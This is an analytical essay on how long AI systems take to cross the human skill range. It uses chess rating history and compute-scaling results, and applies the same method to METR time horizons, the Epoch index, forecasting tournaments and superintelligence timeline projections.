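The table mixes rating pools and kinds of hardware. Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer and Deep Thought on custom chips, while Rybka ran on an ordinary PC. On the Swedish list alone, the leading engine passed 2500 in 1999, so progress from grandmaster to best human took seven years on PCs, compared with 18 in the table.

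### Beating the champion and passing the champion

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before the crossing, but the match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Its score of 3½ out of 6 puts it 58 points above Kasparov, with a standard error of about 140 if we ignore draws. The 95% interval runs from about 220 points below Kasparov to 340 above. Regan's estimate of Deep Blue's rating from the quality of its moves in the match, 2850 give or take 190, is also inconclusive. AI Impacts' page on the human range agrees that the match doesn't show Deep Blue was stronger, but the same group's *Historic trends in chess AI* says that chess AI became superhuman with this match.

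If programs get several tries, one will often win a match before drawing level with the champion in rating. Suppose the best program gains 50 points a year on the champion and they play a six-game match every year, with no draws. The program's chance of winning the match is about 7% when it is 150 points behind, 13% at 100 points and 22% at 50 points, so it has a 37% chance of winning at least one match before it draws level. A forecast of when a computer will beat the world champion therefore has to account for the number of attempts and the length of the matches, as well as the trend in strength.

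The date of the crossing depends on how the Swedish association linked its rating scale to human players. For most of the 1990s, the link was 337 tournament games played against Swedish players from 1987 to 1991, according to *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003). In 2000 the association checked its list against about 100 newer games and lowered every rating by 100 points. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six earlier corrections between 1985 and 1989. All seven corrections lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total, which suggests that engines gained more against one another than against people.

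The leading engine would have passed 2851 in 2002 without the correction of 2000, and in 1999 without any of the seven corrections. Sonas suspected in 2003 that the list had drifted upwards again. If it was another 100 points too high, the leading engine did not pass 2851 until 2008.

Matches against top players suggest 2006 is about right. In 2002 and 2003, the best programs drew matches with Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov. The program Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

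### Crossing times in other domains

| Domain | Time to cross | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 49 years | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 |
| Go | more than 30 years | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 |
| English draughts | more than 30 years | Beginner | Above the best human |
| StarCraft | about 21 years | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 |
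| Recognising images (ImageNet) | 3 years | Untrained person | Trained person |

The figures for draughts and image recognition come from AI Impacts (2020). The three-year figure for image recognition covers the range from an untrained person to a trained one, which is much narrower than the ranges for the other figures.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for when programs entered that range, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years.

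The argument for the end date is better. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version DeepMind announced in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace argues that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. This argument uses the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain of players. The ring attack on KataGo shows that the rule can fail badly in Go, but it is more plausible here because the two AlphaGo versions were the same program playing normally.

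The StarCraft dates are the least reliable. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. That date is for the original game, while the end date is for AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa in StarCraft II, under looser limits than in its later ladder games. Korzekwa describes AlphaStar's level in that match as "high professional", but the page's table lists it as superhuman. The average of these five numbers is not a sound basis for predicting how long AI will take to cross the human range at a new skill.

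### Rating against search depth and computing power

Programs improve because people give them better methods and more computing power, so calendar time is a poor explanation of their progress. In chess, we can measure the effect of computing power directly by having a program play a copy of itself that searches deeper.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the chess machine Belle, measured how its playing strength changed with search depth. He had Belle play 20-game series against a copy that looked one ply further ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Each extra ply was worth about 200 rating points. With 20 games, the standard error of each estimate is about 90 points, so the experiments could not have detected a gradual decline in the gain per ply. A follow-up with Joe Condon did find smaller gains beyond seven plies.

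The computer scientist Ernst Heinz later ran 17,150 games between versions of the engine Fritz 6 that searched 5 to 12 plies. That was enough games to show, with 95% confidence, that each extra ply helped less than the one before.

We can convert plies into computing power. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a program that examined all of them would need about 35 times as much work for each extra ply. Alpha-beta search stops examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes it, which cuts the factor to about 6, according to Regan. If multiplying computing power by 6 adds 200 rating points, multiplying it by 10 adds 200 / log₁₀ 6, or about 257.

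*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found a similar figure in a record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that period, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and the computing power that programs used rose by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware around a rule of 200 points per tenfold increase.

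These historical figures probably overstate the gains from computing, because software improved at the same time. Regan mentions a 2014 test in which a new engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on a machine fifty times faster. At 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing, the faster machine should have given the older engine an advantage of about 410 points, so ten years of better software must have added more than that.

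In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs with DeepMind's AlphaZero method to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the programs' ratings by the same amount, whatever the size of the board.

Jones suggests this may happen because each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, and the program that draws the better strategy wins. If so, a program with twice the computing power would win two games in three, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when computing power is used as the strength. The measured gains were somewhat larger. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros estimate that strength on small Hex boards grew as computing power raised to about 1.3, or 520 points for every tenfold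 increase.

Jones also found that compute used in training can substitute for compute used during play. A lab can therefore reach a given rating by training a bigger model or by giving a smaller one more compute during play, and a forecast that counts only one kind of compute will miss part of the gain.

Gains shrink as play approaches perfection. In Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found that the same straight line held until programs played optimally. Gains slowed more gradually in a recent chess project, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), where search raised a program's rating from 1658 with no search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

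| Case | Kind of computing | Rating gain from ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belle, at shallow depths | Search | about 257 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Search, with software improving too | 242 |
| Hex on small boards | Training | about 520 |
| 2026 chess program, average gain | Search | about 320 |
| 2026 chess program, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | Search | 137 |

A much smaller version of the 2026 program still gained 176 points over that last step, perhaps because a weaker player has more mistakes left for search to correct.

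To turn any of these slopes into a date, a forecaster also needs to predict how fast computing power will grow, which depends on budgets and chip supply as well as engineering.

### A projection from the Swedish list

Suppose someone had tried to forecast the crossing in January 1997, using the leading engine's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 1996 (1994 is missing). The best-fitting straight line is

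rating = 1739 + 54 × (years since the end of 1984)

The line reaches 2851 in mid-2005. The twelve ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 50 points, which gives a 95% range for the crossing from late 2002 to early 2009. Rybka crossed 2851 in mid-2006.

| End of year | Projected rating | 95% range | Actual leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 2604 | 2459–2749 | 2607 |
| 2006 | 2928 | 2747–3110 | 2902 |
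| 2008 | 3037 | 2842–3232 | 3238 |
| 2012 | 3253 | 3029–3477 | 3221 |
| 2023 | 3848 | 3539–4156 | 3586 |

This was easier with hindsight. The year-end figures show no drop in 2000, so the early ones seem to be on the lowered scale. A forecaster in 1997 would have seen ratings about 100 points higher and predicted a crossing in 2003. They would also have had to guess the human target, because Kasparov did not reach 2851 until 1999. The range is probably also too narrow, because the same engine often led for years, so errors in neighbouring years are correlated.

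Still, a straight line predicted a level ten years ahead to within 30 points, even though progress was uneven. The list jumped by 303 points in 2008, when the association introduced both faster computers and Rybka 3. AI Impacts counts this jump as four years of progress. The leader's rating then stayed flat until 2012, by which time the line had caught up. Since then progress has averaged 33 points a year, and by 2023 the leader was 262 points below the line.

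The same line would have forecast the match badly. Four months after our imaginary forecaster chose 2005, Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It ran on special hardware far faster than anything on the Swedish list. The leader of that list was rated only 2418 at the end of 1997.

### What people forecast at the time

In 1968 David Levy, a chess master rated 2380, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½–1½, although the program became the first to win a game against a master. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Another program, HiTech, had passed a rating of 2400 in 1988, so a forecast that Levy would lose once a program reached his rating would have got the date nearly right.

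Kasparov was less cautious. In a 1989 interview that *Chess and Computers* translates, the world champion called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous".

In 1990 two teams of chess programmers reached opposite conclusions about deeper search. Hans Berliner's team, the builders of HiTech, ran many games between versions of its programs and concluded that searching deeper without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, the builders of Deep Thought, projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3400.

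The rule of 200 points per ply gives about the same number. Moravec's chart puts Deep Thought's successor near 2700 at 11 plies, and three and a half more plies would add 700 points, for a total of about 3400. The same chart puts Deep Blue at 2700 to 2750 with 13 plies, where the rule predicts 3100. Hsu's team was right that more search would beat the champion, but the margin was much smaller than its projection implied. The projection was too high because it extended a slope measured at shallow depths to depths where each extra ply was already adding less.

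Sonas (2003) made the opposite mistake in *Man vs Machine*, arguing that computers would not inevitably overtake the top players, and that it might take many years if they did. In October 2003 the leading engine's rating was close to passing Kasparov's, but the evidence for Sonas's view looked strong. The last seven matches between leading programs and players rated 2700 or more had all been drawn. Over about three years the engines' results against people had improved by only 62 points, while the Swedish ratings had risen by about 200.

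Sonas was right that the Swedish list overstated engines' gains against people. But engines and top players were about level, so a gain of even 20 points a year would soon have put the engines ahead. Sonas expected otherwise because the engines' gains had come entirely against players rated below 2550. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik a little over three years after the article appeared.

Go was harder to forecast because the methods changed. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the leading programs' results in games against people of known strength, adjusted for handicap stones. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped, because Go programs could not use the extra speed to search usefully deeper. A new kind of tree search in 2006 let programs benefit from more computing again, and programmers turned to deep neural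 networks late in 2014. Knowing exactly how fast computers were improving would therefore have given a forecaster in 2005 little reason to expect AlphaGo.

In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional. The Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) quotes an expert who by then thought superhuman play was "quite likely" to be within reach. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 16 months later, so the forecast was good, but it came after most of the progress.

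### Extending METR's time horizons

For AI in general, the nearest equivalent of the Swedish list is METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

They extended the trend to tasks that take people a working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, that is 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, or the end of 2028, which is in the early part of their range.

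An error in the human times shifts this date but doesn't change the slope. If METR's participants took ten times as long as they should have, the true horizons are ten times shorter and the date comes 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years, later. A 100-point error in the Swedish scale moved the chess crossing by about the same amount.

Uncertainty about the slope matters more. Among models from 2024, time horizons doubled every 143 days, which would bring the month-long horizon forward to late 2027. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times, the doubling time was about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on clean tasks of the same length. Performance on both groups of tasks followed similar trends, though, which is some evidence that messiness delays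 progress but doesn't reduce the rate of improvement.

The longest task in the original set took people 30 hours, and the trend reaches that length in mid-2027. Measuring a month-long horizon would require longer tasks and timing people on them. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for expert researchers, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $20,000 in wages. About half of METR's human attempts at longer tasks failed.

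### A scale with no people on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It is useful for forecasting because it remains usable after individual benchmarks saturate. According to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, up from the previous record of 169. That five-point gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

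There are no human players on the scale, so 174 has no human percentile. Translating index points into human skill requires a separate comparison of models with people. Jaffe and Sherburn made this translation for experimental research, using TasteVal's comparison of models with expert researchers.

A model's compute multiplier measures how much less computing it needs than the experts do. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 additional index points, but since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A ten-point lead used to correspond to 1.6 times the research efficiency and now corresponds to about 4.5 times. A forecast that translated index points into human skill at the old rate would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

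But this finding depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by how good the final result was, regardless of the computing used. On that measure, models doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of a break.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with people on the same questions, before anyone knows the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question between May and August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

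The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points is like the professionals giving 73% to events to which the bots gave 60%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would have given 72.8%.

Bots went from clearly worse than the best human forecasters to level with them in about one year, while the same progress took many years in chess. The bots are unlikely to be 20 points ahead next year, although a straight line through the last two years would predict it. Many events are hard for anyone to predict, and both teams' scores have a ceiling that depends on the questions. Differences in skill show up less near that ceiling, as they do in games between near-perfect chess engines.

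The tie also doesn't give the bots a percentile, because the averaged forecast of ten professionals is usually better than a single professional's. The bots may therefore be ahead of most individual professionals. Each season has different questions, and an easier or harder set could change the gap even if neither side improved.

### Measuring AI researchers in human gaps

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones relative to the range of human skill. One milestone is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, and another is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The group defines superintelligence, roughly, as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

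Under this rule, if the median chess professional has a rating of 2500, Kasparov's 2851 is 351 points higher, and a superintelligent chess player would need a rating of 2851 + (2 × 351) = 3553. The top engine on the Swedish list passed that in 2020. If the median professional has a rating of 2200, the threshold is 4153, which is above the ceiling that Friedel proposed for chess. The same definition could describe today's engines or something that may be impossible, depending on who counts as a typical professional. In AI research nobody has a rating, so the gap between the median and the best researcher is a matter of judgment.

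In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

TasteVal shows how sensitive capability forecasts are to comparisons with people. In the group's AI Futures Model, the speed of progress after AI takes over coding depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumed in August 2026 that this ability doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index. When Jaffe and Sherburn used their figure of 4.6 points instead, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the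 chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

They call these naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. Their 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. The calculation also assumes that AI improves equally fast at parts of research that TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving.

### Does the method carry over?

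The best argument for extending curves is that it has worked before. A line through twelve ratings predicted the chess crossing to within about a year, and Jones's programs improved smoothly as their computing grew. In one similar test of METR's trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted only the 2023–2025 models, leaving out the shortest tasks, and the result agreed with the trend since 2019. A measured gap also gives people more warning than an announcement does. In 1990 many people could dismiss the idea of a computer champion, but anyone could see from the Swedish list how far engines had to go and how fast they were improving.

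The comparison is weaker where a job needs several skills. A chess rating summarises one activity, and a program rated above the best human will win most games. Language models are uneven, as their Codeforces results on different types of problem show. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and the dates when a model reaches human level in them have a standard deviation of two years. If the dates are independent, the model reaches human level in the last skill about three years after the average date. A forecast based on the model's average score would be about three years too early for the whole job, though the model could do much of the work before then.

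Human data are also scarcer. The Swedish association used a few hundred games to link its scale to human players and still had to lower it seven times. Most kinds of work have no equivalent of the FIDE rating list, and measuring even a few dozen experts is expensive. METR's work and Jaffe and Sherburn's work each depend on a small group of people whose skill relative to others in their field we don't know.

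The most important difference may be that the rules of chess stayed the same, so the Swedish association could run an engine from 1990 against one from 2005 to see how much engines had improved. AI benchmarks become obsolete quickly, because models come to solve nearly every task or train on the answers, and researchers must then link each replacement to the old scale and to human scores. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to make their tasks last longer by keeping them secret and choosing ones where the best possible score is far above what the experts achieved. If the tasks stay secret, researchers can give them to new models for several years and compare the scores with the original experts' results.
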